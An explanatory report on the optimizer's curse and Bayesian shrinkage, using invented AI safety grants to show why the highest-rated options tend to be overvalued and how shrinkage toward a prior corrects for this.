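# The optimizer's curse and Bayesian shrinkage in estimating the value of grants

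## What is a modeled grant value, and how can it be wrong?

The optimizer's curse is the tendency of an option chosen for its high estimated value to be worth less than that estimate. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, named the effect and showed that it appears even when the individual estimates are unbiased. It arises whenever someone scores several options with imperfect estimates and picks the one with the best score, as when a government chooses among road schemes or a philanthropic funder chooses among grants. Smith and Winkler proposed correcting for it with Bayesian shrinkage, which moves each estimate toward what the funder would have expected of such an option beforehand, and moves it further when the estimate is less precise.

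Funders of AI safety work have particular reason to care about errors in modeled grant values. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (2026), Hazell, who had just left the funder Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), guessed that 30 to 60 people worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants full time, and expected them to direct more than a billion dollars in 2026. No trial can measure whether one of those grants made advanced AI less dangerous, so its estimated value rests mostly on judgment.

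### A grant as a product of guesses

An expected-value model multiplies how good a result would be by how likely the money is to bring it about, and divides by the cost. Take an invented case. A funder considers giving $500,000 to a small team that wants to build a test for AI models that hide dangerous abilities. Without the money the team will disband. The funder's program officer puts the chance that the test works and a leading AI company adopts it at 2%. She guesses that adoption would lower the probability of an AI catastrophe by 0.01 percentage points, which is 100 in a million. Then:

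0.02 × 100 millionths = 2 millionths of risk removed, on average

2 millionths ÷ $0.5 million = 4 millionths per million dollars

That final 4 is the grant's estimated value, V, which is its expected good per dollar according to the funder's model. The funder compares V with a funding bar, the value per dollar below which it declines a grant. *My cost effectiveness unit*, a post on comparing AI safety donations, quotes a bar of about a 0.01 percentage point reduction in existential risk per $100 million, which the grantmaker Linch described in 2021 as very fragile. On the scale used here that bar is 1, so the invented grant's estimated value is four times the bar.

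Real models have the same structure, usually with more steps. One illustration in the same post is a $50 million political committee for AI safety. The writer supposes that the committee raises the chance of the US government becoming permanently excellent on AI safety by 0.1 percentage points, and that such a government would cut the risk of an AI takeover by 30 percentage points. Multiplying these gives a reduction of 0.03 points for $50 million, or 6 on the scale above. The writer warns that some of the numbers in these illustrations are placeholders.

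Each factor can go wrong in its own way. The chance of success has to be the part that the money causes, which is easy to miss when a project would probably succeed anyway. In *Using forecasts to inform donation decisions*, an employee of the forecasting company FutureSearch reports running its AI forecaster on 18 open AI safety proposals, with and without a donation. For a journalism project, the chance that official government proceedings would cite its work came out at 78% with no donation and 81% with full funding. A careless model would multiply by 81%, and a careful one by 3%. (The forecasts are automated and nobody has yet been able to check them, so they illustrate the point and measure little.)

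A model can also overstate a grant's value by dividing a program's whole effect by its whole budget. This gives the average value of a dollar, but a new donor adds the last dollars, which generally do less. *My cost effectiveness unit* estimates that the average is 1.5 to 50 times the value of those last dollars.

### True value and outcome

Smith and Winkler measure an estimate's error against a "true value", the expected value that an analysis would reach with unlimited time, money and computing power. In a passage reprinted in Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019), they contrast a $50,000 consulting study with the millions of dollars that calculating the true value might cost. The word "true" has drawn objections because this value still depends on what the decision maker knows.

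The true value is itself an expectation. Suppose the program officer could study the $500,000 grant for as long as she liked, and concluded that the team's test had a 1% chance of being adopted and would reduce risk by 50 millionths if it were. The true value would then be 1, compared with an estimate of 4. This gap between the estimated and true value of a chosen grant is its overstatement. The grant will actually reduce risk by either 50 millionths or nothing, so no possible outcome equals the true value.

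A grant with a real 2% chance of success fails 98 times in 100, so one failure does not show that anyone inflated the estimate. Even a long run of failures is weak evidence. If a funder makes 100 independent grants, each with a true 2% chance, all of them will fail about 13% of the time. If the true chance were 0.5%, meaning the model had overstated it fourfold, all 100 would fail about 61% of the time. Seeing 100 failures should therefore make the funder more suspicious of its model, but would not prove that the model overstated the chance.

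A successful grant proves just as little. Hazell quotes Alexander Berger, the head of Coefficient Giving, on a first grant of $250,000 in 2019 to a students' side project that became MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers. Its first cohort had five fellows, and it now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 each. That is a striking return on a small speculative grant, but people recall this grant because it worked, so it doesn't show whether the funder's estimates for such grants are right on average.

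*What Causes Post-Decision Disappointment?* (Vilkkumaa and Liesiö, 2022) defines an option's true value as what it yields once someone carries it out, rather than its expected value. The difference matters little for a road, whose final cost is not wildly far from the forecast. For a grant with a 2% chance of success, the two values are very different, and only the expected value is a fair standard for judging the estimate.

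### Noise, and why it comes in multiples

Noise is the random difference between a grant's estimated value and its true value. In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the blogger titotal attributes it to mistaken assumptions, bad guesses, arithmetic errors and chance in trial results. Estimates made without statistics have noise too, such as when a funder ranks grants by gut feeling.

An estimate is unbiased if it is right on average, before anyone selects among estimates. If many equally competent analysts independently valued the same grant with an unbiased method, some would come out high and others low, but their errors would average out to zero. The individual errors could still be large. Their size is usually measured by the standard deviation, which is roughly the typical distance of an estimate from the true value. When errors follow the normal distribution (the bell curve), about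 two thirds of estimates fall within one standard deviation of the true value and about 95% within two. In titotal's simulations, the errors have a standard deviation of 50 lives per million dollars for well-evidenced charities and 200 for speculative ones, though both kinds of estimate can be unbiased.

A plus-or-minus figure suits errors that add, but a grant model multiplies its inputs, so their errors multiply too. If the program officer's estimate of the chance is three times too high and her estimate of the effect is ten times too high, V is thirty times too high. Limpert, Stahel and Abbt (2001) state in *Log-normal Distributions across the Sciences* that many independent influences produce a normal distribution when they add and a lognormal one when they multiply, meaning that the logarithm of the result is normally distributed. Taking logarithms turns multiplication into addition,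 so the bell curve and its standard deviation apply again. The natural unit for the noise in a modeled grant is therefore an order of magnitude, which is a factor of ten, or one step on the base-10 log scale.

Suppose the officer's guesses at the invented grant's chance of success have a standard deviation of a factor of 3, or 0.48 orders of magnitude, and her guesses at its effect have a standard deviation of a factor of 10, or 1 order. If the two errors are independent, the noise in V is the square root of 0.48² + 1², which is about 1.1 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 13. A grant whose true value is 1 would then get an estimate between 0.08 and 13 about two times in three. The total is smaller than the sum of the two errors because they sometimes offset each other. They offset less if the officer's enthusiasm for the team has raised both guesses.

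The size of the factors is a matter of judgment. *My cost effectiveness unit* works through a much more precise case, with four independent factors that are each within a factor of 1.3 of the right figure half the time. Their product is within a factor of 1.7 half the time, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about a third of an order of magnitude. The writer thinks most people's numbers are so poor that their conclusions would depend more on errors than on real differences between opportunities, and claims to do better but doesn't offer to prove it. A comment on the post describes an experiment in which Nuño Sempere asked six researchers to value pieces of research by comparing them in pairs. Their answers were inconsistent and varied widely from person to person.

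The lognormal scale excludes zero and negative numbers, so it cannot represent a grant that does harm. With noise in orders of magnitude, an unbiased estimate is one whose logarithm is right on average, so V is as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. The plain average of such estimates is still above the true value, because an overestimate can be a hundred times the true value while an underestimate cannot fall below zero. With noise of 1.1 orders of magnitude, the plain average is roughly 25 times the true value, even for a funder who looks at only one grant.

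### What the funder knew beforehand

A funder usually has some expectation of a grant's value before seeing an estimate. Before seeing the officer's figure of 4, for example, it may expect from experience that most grants of this kind have true values well below 1. The distribution of true values it expects is called the prior. Combining the prior with the estimate, while allowing for the estimate's noise, gives the posterior, which is the distribution of true values that are still credible. The mean of the posterior is the corrected expected value. The noisier the estimate, the closer this mean stays to the prior mean, and in the standard case it can be calculated with a simple formula.

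Leaving out the prior changes how confident a comparison looks. *My cost effectiveness unit* calculates that, with the noise described above, a third of an order of magnitude, a grant that looks 2.1 times as good as another has a 75% chance of being better if we take both estimates at face value. It adds that how far to trust such a result also depends on one's prior evidence.

An instinctive skeptic is also using a prior, whether or not they could state it. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a post on Smith and Winkler's paper, imagines Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell doubting a complex analysis that gives work on AI risk an astronomical expected value. The post concludes that some doubt is justified.

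### Bias, noise and selection

A funder whose grants turn out worse than its models promised may be suffering from any of three faults, which have different cures.

Bias is error that pushes every estimate in the same direction. It can come from optimism or advocacy. Applicants have an interest in a high figure, though Hazell found the great majority of them relatively honest. Grantmakers advocate too. Hazell describes a big part of the job as translating good proposals for senior colleagues who lack the time to investigate, and arguing for those proposals. If the bias is the same for all grants, such as a doubling, it doesn't change their ranking, and a funder that knows its size can halve every estimate. Until it does, some grants below the funding bar will appear to clear it.

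Noise makes some estimates too high and others too low, but does not shift their average. If a funder picked many grants by lottery, and its estimates were noisy but unbiased, the grants' total value would be close to the estimated total. More research on each grant reduces the noise.

The rest of this report concerns the optimizer's curse, in which choosing the grants with the highest estimates turns random errors into a tendency to overestimate the chosen grants. Suppose two grants both have a true value of 1, and the officer's estimates happen to be 4 and 0.25. The funder picks the grant estimated at 4, which is worth a quarter of its estimate even though nobody exaggerated. It never learns that it underrated the other grant, because it never makes that grant. Smith and Winkler prove the general result for unbiased estimates.

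Vilkkumaa and Liesiö separate bias from selection in a simple case. Four options each have a true value of zero, and their estimates have a bias of 0.5 and noise with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate is too high by 1.53 on average, with 0.5 coming from bias and 1.03 from selection. With only one option, there is no selection, and the average overstatement is 0.5.

Transport planners have argued over the same distinction. Bent Flyvbjerg and his colleagues found that builders of roads and railways persistently underestimate costs and overestimate demand. They concluded that promoters misrepresent their projects, since honest errors would scatter around zero. Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013), in *Optimism bias in project appraisal*, reply that this doesn't follow, because errors are observed only for projects that were selected. They took 461 proposed Swedish investments, treated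 the listed costs and benefits as true, added unbiased random errors, and simulated a planner choosing the 100 with the highest ratio of benefit to cost. The chosen projects overran their costs and fell short on benefits by about 15% when the errors had a standard deviation of 30%, and by about 30% when it was 50%. Average overruns in the 21 studies Eliasson and Fosgerau cite range from 0% to 50%, so honest errors could produce most of what Flyvbjerg observed. The simulation cannot show that honest errors did produce it, and Eliasson and Fosgerau do not claim that promoters never misrepresent their projects.

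Vilkkumaa and Liesiö then analyzed data on 5,610 decisions about transport projects between 2000 and 2014. They attribute only about 24% of a total cost overrun of $2.77 billion to bias, and the rest to selection. The split depends on their statistical model, because nobody knows what the rejected alternatives would have cost. Still, it is a reason not to judge forecasters by completed projects alone, a common practice that tends to count the effect of selection as bias.

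A transport agency can at least compare its cost estimate with the final bill. The funder of the $500,000 grant will learn whether a company adopted the test, but nobody will ever observe whether the probability of a catastrophe fell by 100 in a million.

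## Why is the highest estimate usually too high?

Without outcomes to check estimates against, the argument that a funder overestimates the value of the grants it chooses must come from probability theory. Smith and Winkler give a short proof. It assumes that each estimate is unbiased, and it holds for any number of options and any amount of noise.

### The proof

A grant has a true value μ (mu) and an estimated value V. A funder estimates several grants and picks the one with the highest V. In the formulas below, "chosen" refers to this grant and "best" refers to the grant with the highest μ. The funder doesn't know which grant is best and may or may not have picked it.

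The chosen grant's estimate is at least as high as the best grant's estimate, because the funder picked the highest. The chosen grant's true value is at most the best grant's true value, because no grant has a higher one. Subtracting true values from estimates gives:

V(chosen) − μ(chosen) ≥ V(best) − μ(best)

We can average both sides over all the errors the funder might have made. The errors don't affect which grant is best, and that grant's estimate is unbiased, so the right side averages to zero. The left side is the overstatement, so the average overstatement is at least zero. We can't apply the same reasoning directly to the chosen grant, because the errors affect which grant is chosen.

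The same steps put three quantities in order:

average V(chosen) ≥ μ(best) ≥ average μ(chosen)

The highest estimate is therefore, on average, above the true value of even the best grant, and the funder sometimes picks a grant that isn't the best.

The average overstatement is zero only if the best grant is certain to get the highest estimate, as it would be if errors never exceeded 1 and the best grant led every other by more than 2. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019), a blog post that presents the same proof, notes that any chance of a wrong choice makes the winning estimate too high on average. The winning estimate is also too high on average when all the grants are equally good, even though no choice is then wrong. With normally distributed noise, every grant has some chance of getting the highest estimate, so the average overstatement is always positive, though it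 can be tiny.

### How large the overstatement gets

Smith and Winkler illustrate the result with three options that all have a true value of exactly zero. The estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate falls below zero only if all three do, which happens one time in eight. On average it is 0.85, so someone who takes it at face value expects 0.85 and gets zero. When three options are equally good, the average overstatement is 85% of the errors' standard deviation, whatever its size.

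With two options, the higher estimate equals the average of the two estimates plus half the gap between them. If both estimates are unbiased, their average is unbiased too, but the gap is never negative. If the options are equally good and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, the gap averages 1.13, so the higher estimate is too high by about 0.56 on average.

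The overstatement grows with the number of options, to 1.54 for ten. In Ben-Haim's general formula, the probability that the highest of n independent estimates falls below some level is the probability that one estimate does, raised to the power n. The average calculated from this is 2.51 for 100 options and 3.24 for 1,000. The overstatement grows slowly, and much of it is already present with only a handful of options.

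These errors are larger for grants, whose estimates can be off by orders of magnitude. Suppose the program officer from the earlier example values ten proposals, each with a true value of 1, and the noise in her estimates is 1.1 orders of magnitude. The highest estimate will be too high by about 1.54 × 1.1 = 1.7 orders, or a factor of 50. With 100 proposals, the factor is nearly 600. Identical true values are an extreme assumption, but the example shows that a very high estimate from a long list is weak evidence of a very good grant.

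Most funders approve every grant above a funding bar instead of picking a single winner. This can also select for overestimates, even when a funder considers only one grant. Suppose a grant's true value is exactly at the bar. The officer's estimate will clear the bar half the time, and those estimates will be too high by an average of 0.8 standard deviations of the noise. If that standard deviation is 1.1 orders of magnitude, the approved grant will typically look seven or eight times as good as it is.

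Selection also makes the margins of error that analysts attach to their estimates unreliable. Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2019), in *Inference on Winners*, make this point about the policy that performs best in a randomized trial and the investment strategy that performs best in historical data, so measuring each option carefully doesn't remove the problem. Without selection, an interval of 1.96 standard deviations either side of an estimate contains the true value 95% of the time. When the options are equally good, it does so 78% of the time for the highest of ten estimates and 8% of the time for the highest of 100.

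### When some options really are better

Real grants differ in value, which helps the funder because a grant far better than the others will probably get the highest estimate even without a lucky error. Smith and Winkler examined this with three options with equally spaced true values, such as −1, 0 and 1, again with noise of 1.

Smith and Winkler's original figures were wrong. After Tim Nieman of Geomatrix Consultants alerted them, they attributed the mistake to an error in their simulation and published new figures in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007). The overstatement is larger than they had first reported and falls more slowly as the differences between the options grow. Ben-Haim reprinted the wrong figures as late as 2019.

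| Gap between neighboring true values | Average overstatement, as printed in 2006 | Average overstatement, corrected in 2007 | Chance of picking the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 0.6 | 0.39 | 0.71 | 59% |
| 1.0 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 1.4 | 0.12 | 0.39 | 83% |
| 2.0 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3.0 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 98% |

The printed figures match, to within about 0.01, the average highest estimate minus the true value of the best option. This ignores the times when the decision maker chooses a worse option. With a gap of 1.0, the highest estimate averages 1.22, which is 0.22 above the best option's true value of 1. But the decision maker picks the middle option about 22% of the time and the worst about 5% of the time, so the chosen option is worth only 0.68 on average. The overstatement is therefore 1.22 − 0.68 = 0.54.

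A gap of 1.0 is as large as the noise. The program officer's noise is a factor of 13, so for her this gap would mean three grants with true values of about 0.08, 1 and 13. Even then, she would pick the best grant only 73% of the time, and the winning estimate would typically be about four times too high.

She still does much better than if she had chosen at random. In the simulation, picking the highest of the three estimates yields an average of 0.68, compared with 0 for a random pick. When every estimate is equally noisy, the option with the highest estimate is still the best choice, and the mistake is to take that estimate at face value. If some estimates are noisier than others, that option may not be the best choice.

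### Errors that the estimates share

The examples so far assume that the estimates' errors are independent. Smith and Winkler point out that estimates often share an input. Different plans for developing an oil field may all depend on one estimate of how much oil it holds, and if that estimate is too high, every plan looks too good.

The effect occurs even when two options are equally good and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by the same fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, so the chosen option is overestimated by half the fixed amount on average. If the errors always match, both estimates are equally likely to be too high or too low, so the average overestimate is zero. If the errors are always opposite, the option whose estimate is too high is always chosen, so the overestimate is the full amount.

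An error shared by all the estimates raises or lowers them together, so only errors that differ between options affect which estimate is highest. Suppose the officer's ten proposals all aim at the same result, so each estimate uses her single guess at how much that result would reduce the risk of catastrophe. That guess has a standard deviation of 1 order of magnitude, and her guesses at each team's chance of success have a standard deviation of 0.48. Only the errors in the guesses about the teams differ between proposals, so the highest estimate is too high by about 1.54 × 0.48 = 0.74 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of 5.5. If all the errors were independent, the factor would be 50.

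The shared error remains, though. It would average out over many fresh guesses, but a funder that uses the same guess every year repeats the same error each time, so in practice it behaves like a bias.

Correlation between the estimates cannot reverse the basic result, because the proof assumes only that each estimate is unbiased, not that the estimates are independent. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) makes a similar point about treatments tested on the same patients and machine learning models scored on the same data. Its argument uses Jensen's inequality, which here means that the average of the highest score is at least as high as the highest average score.

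### Auctions

People sometimes call the optimizer's curse the winner's curse, a name that comes from auctions. *The Winner's Curse* (Thaler, 1988) traces that idea to Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield, who published it in 1971. They had noticed that oil companies were earning surprisingly little on drilling rights in the Gulf of Mexico. If the rights to a tract are worth the same to every company, and each company's estimate is unbiased, the company with the highest estimate tends to bid the most, so the winner is likely to have overestimated.

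The optimizer's curse is mathematically similar to the winner's curse. In an auction, many people estimate the value of one item, and competition picks out the most optimistic of them. The optimizer's curse can affect a single decision maker who has no competitors but estimates the value of many options. An auction winner may lose money by paying more than the item is worth, or may make a smaller profit than expected. Thaler counts both as versions of the winner's curse, and the second is closer to what happens to a funder.

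Both problems can affect the same grant. If five funders independently assess a proposal and it goes ahead whenever one of them rates it highly enough, the funder that pays will tend to be the one that most overrated it. That funder may also have chosen the proposal because it ranked highest on its own list.

Thaler describes an experiment in which Max Bazerman and William Samuelson auctioned jars of coins and other small objects, each jar worth $8, to MBA students in 48 auctions. The students' average guess was $5.13, but the average winning bid was $10.01. A funder whose estimates are too low on average can therefore still overvalue the grants it selects.

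Evidence from real auctions is more mixed. Mead, Moseidjord and Sorensen studied 1,223 Gulf of Mexico leases issued between 1954 and 1969, and calculated an average loss of $192,128 per lease. Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau analyzed the same sales with a lower discount rate and other assumptions, and found that the companies made profits. They also found that 12 of 18 frequent bidders would have earned more by bidding less. Even if the leases paid off, companies with a lot of money at stake seem to have underestimated the effect of selection.

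A rational bidder avoids overpaying by estimating what the tract is probably worth given that its own bid won, and bidding less. Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian correction that similarly lowers a high estimate before anyone acts on it.

### Regression to the mean

Regression to the mean is the tendency of extreme measurements to be followed by less extreme ones. A student who gets the top mark in one exam will usually do a little worse in the next, because the top mark was partly good luck. The student with the lowest mark will usually do better, because that mark was partly bad luck. This happens even if nobody uses the marks to choose a student.

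The optimizer's curse requires a choice among options, and it holds even for a fixed set that doesn't come from any larger population. It is closely linked to regression to the mean, because a new estimate of the winner would be lower on average. In the three-option example with a gap of 1.0, the winning estimate averages 1.22. If a second analyst valued the winner with an independent, unbiased method, the new estimate would average 0.68. This is the average true value of the chosen option, and it is still above the group's mean of 0.

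*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* describes a method that uses two independent estimates of every option, one to choose an option and the other to predict its value. The prediction is unbiased because its errors did not affect the choice. However, the funder chooses using only half of the information. The method also fails if the funder drops the winner whenever the second estimate is disappointing, because that estimate then affects the selection.

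### Who noticed it

Others had noticed the effect outside auctions before Smith and Winkler, who credit K. C. Brown and Harrison and March. Brown wrote in 1974 about an apparent bias in revenue estimates for capital investment projects. In 1984, Harrison and March used the term "postdecision surprise" for the difference between what a decision maker expected and what happened. Neither paper used the name "optimizer's curse". Smith and Winkler also argued that their fellow decision analysts did not understand the effect well.

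The statistician Andrew Gelman, with Erwann Rogard and Hao Lu, independently reached a similar result in a 2007 paper, "Evaluation of multilevel decision trees", though he considers Smith and Winkler's paper the better of the two (Gelman 2026, *The optimizer's curse*). A commenter on Gelman's 2026 note recalls that *The World of Mathematics*, a 1956 collection, described contractors who win by underestimating their costs. If that memory is right, the auction version is older than the 1971 paper.

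Gelman and his coauthors studied many separate choices between two options, while Smith and Winkler studied one choice among many. The Gelman result matters to funders that hope a large portfolio will average out the errors. Suppose a funder works in 50 areas and picks the better-looking of two equally good grants in each. If the funder added up 50 unselected estimates, their random errors would mostly cancel. But the estimate for each selected grant is too high by 0.56 times the noise on average, so the total is too high by 28 times the noise, and the gap grows as the funder adds areas.

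### Gut feeling

The proof applies even if a funder doesn't use numbers, because it doesn't depend on where V comes from. V can be a figure from a spreadsheet or the program officer's sense of how promising a proposal is. All that matters is that she chooses the option she rates highest and expects it to be as good as she rated it. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* opens with two situations that few people model, checkout lines that turn out slower than expected and second dates that are less exciting than the first.

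Suppose the officer reads 30 proposals and backs the one that excites her most. Her excitement depends partly on the project's merit, and partly on how well the applicants write and her mood that day. If the 30 projects are equally good, she will overrate the winner by about two standard deviations of those irrelevant influences. The scattered answers in Sempere's experiment suggest that these influences can be large. She will also have more trouble noticing the overstatement than a modeler would, because she never wrote down a number to compare with the result.

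The best defense of gut feeling is that an experienced person may already discount things that look too good. If so, her impressions are not unbiased estimates in Smith and Winkler's sense, and the discount could offset the curse. Some evidence supports this for people who get clear feedback. In an experiment that Thaler describes, Dyer, Kagel and Levin found that construction managers bidding in laboratory auctions fell for the winner's curse as badly as students did. The researchers concluded that the managers avoided it at work through rules of thumb specific to their trade, which did not carry over to the laboratory.

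Feedback alone may not be enough either. Weiner, Bazerman and Carroll gave 69 MBA students a problem about buying a company, in which the seller accepts an offer only if the company is worth no more than the offer. Any positive bid loses money on average. The students played 20 rounds for real money and saw the result of each one, but only five learned to bid a dollar or less. An AI safety funder gets far less feedback, so it has little reason to trust that it already discounts its estimates by the right amount instinctively.

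## How does Bayesian shrinkage correct an estimate?

Bayesian shrinkage takes a weighted average of the estimate and the prior mean, so the funder needs a rule for setting the weights. Websites that rank products by customer reviews have a smaller version of this problem. GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), a post by Holden Karnofsky, describes the formula used by the beer-rating site BeerAdvocate. It in effect added ten imaginary reviews to each beer's real ones, all at the site's average rating of 3.66 stars. A beer with three five-star reviews scored (3 × 5 + 10 × 3.66) ÷ 13 = 3.97, while a beer with 100 five-star reviews scored 4.88.

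The imaginary reviews are a prior. A grant has no review count, so the weight on the prior depends on how noisy the grant's estimate is.

### The formula

Suppose the true values of a certain kind of grant follow a normal distribution, called the prior, with mean m and standard deviation P. The funder's estimate V of one such grant is its true value μ plus a normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation N. The funder knows V and wants to know μ.

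Under Bayes' rule, the probability of a true value given the estimate is proportional to the product of two things: how common that true value is among such grants, and how likely a grant with that true value is to get the estimate V. For normal distributions, these are proportional to e raised to the power −(μ − m)²/2P² and e raised to the power −(V − μ)²/2N². Multiplying them adds the exponents, so the most probable μ is the one that minimizes

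(μ − m)²/P² + (V − μ)²/N²

The minimum is where the slope is zero, which means

(μ − m)/P² = (V − μ)/N²

Solving for μ gives the corrected value:

corrected value = m + w × (V − m), with w = 1 ÷ (1 + (N/P)²)

The sum being minimized is quadratic in μ, so the posterior is also a normal distribution, and its most probable value is its mean. The shrinkage weight w is the fraction of the distance from m to V that remains after the correction. If the noise has half the prior's standard deviation, w is 0.8. If the two standard deviations are equal, w is 0.5, and if the noise's is twice the prior's, w is 0.2. Because w depends only on this ratio, even very noisy estimates need little correction if the grants' true values vary much more than the noise. Both standard deviations are hard to measure.

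We can also write the corrected value as the average of m and V, each weighted by its precision, which is 1 divided by the variance (the standard deviation squared). The posterior's precision is the sum of the two precisions. Dario Amodei worked this out for GiveWell's post, which gives the example of a prior centered on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and an estimate of 10. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the corrected value is 5. If the noise has a standard deviation of 10, an error of ordinary size could explain the whole estimate, and the corrected value is only about 0.1.

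Shrinkage also raises estimates that fall below the prior mean. If the prior mean is 5 and w is 0.5, an estimate of 1 becomes 3. The philosopher Toby Ord, commenting on GiveWell's post, said that he would also adjust below-average estimates upward. A funder that only lowers estimates is correcting for something else, such as optimism.

### Why the winner is no longer overstated

Smith and Winkler recommend ranking options by their posterior means instead of their estimates. Their second proposition is that someone who picks the option with the highest posterior mean will, on average, get that value.

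The proof takes the estimates as given. Each grant's posterior mean is then the average of the true values it might have. The estimates alone determine which grant the funder chooses, so the average true value of the chosen grant is its posterior mean. This holds for every possible set of estimates, so it also holds on average across all of them.

Raw estimates fail because they are right on average only for a given true value, which the funder doesn't know. The funder does know the estimates when it chooses, so it needs values that are right on average given those estimates, and posterior means are. Smith and Winkler call this a matter of "proper conditioning", in a passage that a commenter quotes under *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

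The proof does not depend on the number of options. Suppose the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the noise also has a standard deviation of 1, so w is 0.5. With ten grants, the highest estimate averages 2.18 and the chosen grant's true value averages 1.09. With 100 grants, these averages are 3.55 and 1.77. Halving the highest estimate gives the correct average in both cases. The correction is larger with 100 grants because the highest estimate is, on average, further from the prior mean, so the formula needs no separate adjustment for the number of grants.

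Another commenter on the same post objects that the adjusted estimates are still estimates, so they should suffer from the same problem. They don't if the prior and the assumed noise are right, because the posterior mean already allows for the luck that helps an option get selected. If either is wrong, the objection holds. Suppose the funder in the last example thinks that the true values have a standard deviation of 1, but it is really 0.5. The funder halves its estimates when it should multiply them by 0.2. On average, it then overstates the winner of ten options by 0.52 and the winner of 100 by 0.84, so the error again grows with the number of options.

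A prior with the wrong mean also causes errors. Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, studied the online experiments that companies such as Meta, their employer, use to choose between product changes. A 2026 paper with the same title tests shrinkage with a prior mean of zero on effects whose true average is above zero. As the true average rises, shrinkage overcorrects more and the raw estimates become more accurate. A hybrid method that sets a separate amount of shrinkage for each experiment beats the raw estimates across the range tested, though ordinary shrinkage does better when the true average is close to zero.

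Ben-Haim questions where a decision maker would get the probability distributions. He proposes asking instead how wrong an estimate could be before the option failed to meet a minimum requirement. If the estimate is 10, the requirement is 4 and a unit of error is 3, the estimate could be two units too high and the option would still meet the requirement. This method needs no prior, but it doesn't estimate what the chosen option is probably worth. Among options with equal units of error, it also still selects the one with the highest estimate, so that estimate is still too high on average.

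Even with the right prior, shrinkage underrates the best grants and overrates the worst. If w is 0.5, a grant whose true value is 2 above the prior mean will get a corrected value that averages only 1 above it. A funder accepts this because it cannot tell from a high estimate alone whether the grant is exceptional or the estimate is too high by chance. *Inference about quantitative traits under selection*, a genetics paper, discusses a similar confusion over the word "unbiased". With known variances, selection leaves the posterior for genetic effects unchanged, but the paper rejects the common claim that the resulting predictions therefore remain unbiased in the frequentist sense, which judges a method by its average over repeated samples.

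The genetic claim also assumes that the analysis includes all the records used for selection. Funders need similar care. If a program officer values each grant with three models and passes on only the highest figure, she has selected before anyone applies the formula. A funder that then shrinks the figure as if it were an ordinary estimate will still overestimate the grant's value.

Removing the overstatement does not necessarily lead to a better choice of grant. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which deals with randomized experiments, distinguishes overstating the winner's value from the regret of having picked the wrong option, and shows that the best correction depends on which one the decision maker wants to reduce. When all grants share one prior and one noise level, shrinkage leaves their order unchanged, so it cannot reduce the regret.

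### The overstatement of a whole portfolio

A funder that approves every grant above a bar can use the same formula to calculate how much it overstates its portfolio. Each grant's estimate exceeds its corrected value by (1 − w) × (V − m). If the grants share the same prior and noise, averaging over the funded ones gives:

average overstatement = (1 − w) × (mean estimate of funded grants − prior mean)

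Suppose a charity funder's prior mean is 100 lives saved per million dollars, and it gives its estimates a weight w of 0.4. The grants it funds have an average estimate of 300. These estimates overstate the grants' value by an average of 0.6 × 200 = 120, so the funder should expect to save 180 lives per million dollars. It doesn't need to know how many proposals it rejected, because stricter selection raises the average estimate of the funded grants, which the calculation already uses.

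Mudd and colleagues note that the bias in their setting grows with the noise and with the selection threshold, and the same is true for grants. Suppose grants have a median true value equal to the funding bar, and both the prior and the noise have a standard deviation of 0.5 orders of magnitude. If the funder approves every grant whose estimate clears the bar, the typical funded grant is overstated by a factor of 1.9. If it approves only grants with estimates of at least ten times the bar, the funded grants are better, but the typical one is overstated by a factor of 4.6.

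### Estimates that are wrong by a factor

Those last figures come from applying the same method to the logarithms of the prior, the estimate and the noise. Converting the answer back requires some care.

Take a grant with an estimated value of 10 times the funding bar. The prior has a median of 1 times the bar and a standard deviation of 0.5 orders of magnitude, and the noise is also 0.5. On the base-10 log scale, the prior's center is 0 and the estimate is 1. Then:

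w = 1 ÷ (1 + (0.5 ÷ 0.5)²) = 0.5

posterior center = 0 + 0.5 × (1 − 0) = 0.5

posterior median = 10^0.5 = 3.2 times the bar

The posterior's standard deviation is the noise times the square root of w, or 0.35 orders of magnitude. The true value therefore has about a two-thirds chance of being between 1.4 and 7.1 times the bar, and about an 8% chance of being below it.

This range is symmetrical on the log scale, but in ordinary units it extends 4 above the median and only 1.8 below it, so the mean of the possible true values is above the median. For a lognormal distribution, the mean is the median multiplied by 10^(1.15 × s²), where s is the standard deviation in orders of magnitude and 1.15 is half the natural logarithm of 10. Here the multiplier is 1.39, so the posterior mean is 4.4 times the bar.

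A funder that wants to do the most good in expectation should use the mean, 4.4, rather than the median, 3.2. If it made 100 such grants of $1 million each, about half would have true values above 3.2. But together they would do about as much good as $440 million spent at the bar, because the best grants exceed the median by more than the worst fall short of it. The gap between the mean and the median grows with uncertainty. With a posterior standard deviation of 1 order of magnitude, the mean is 14 times the median and depends heavily on rare, very valuable grants.

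The prior's mean is also higher than its median, at 1.94 compared with 1, so grants of this kind beat the bar on average. A funder that thinks the average grant only just meets the bar should set the median at 0.52, which would lower the posterior mean for the estimate of 10 from 4.4 to 3.2. When values vary by multiples, "our prior is centered on the bar" is ambiguous, because it could refer to the median or the mean.

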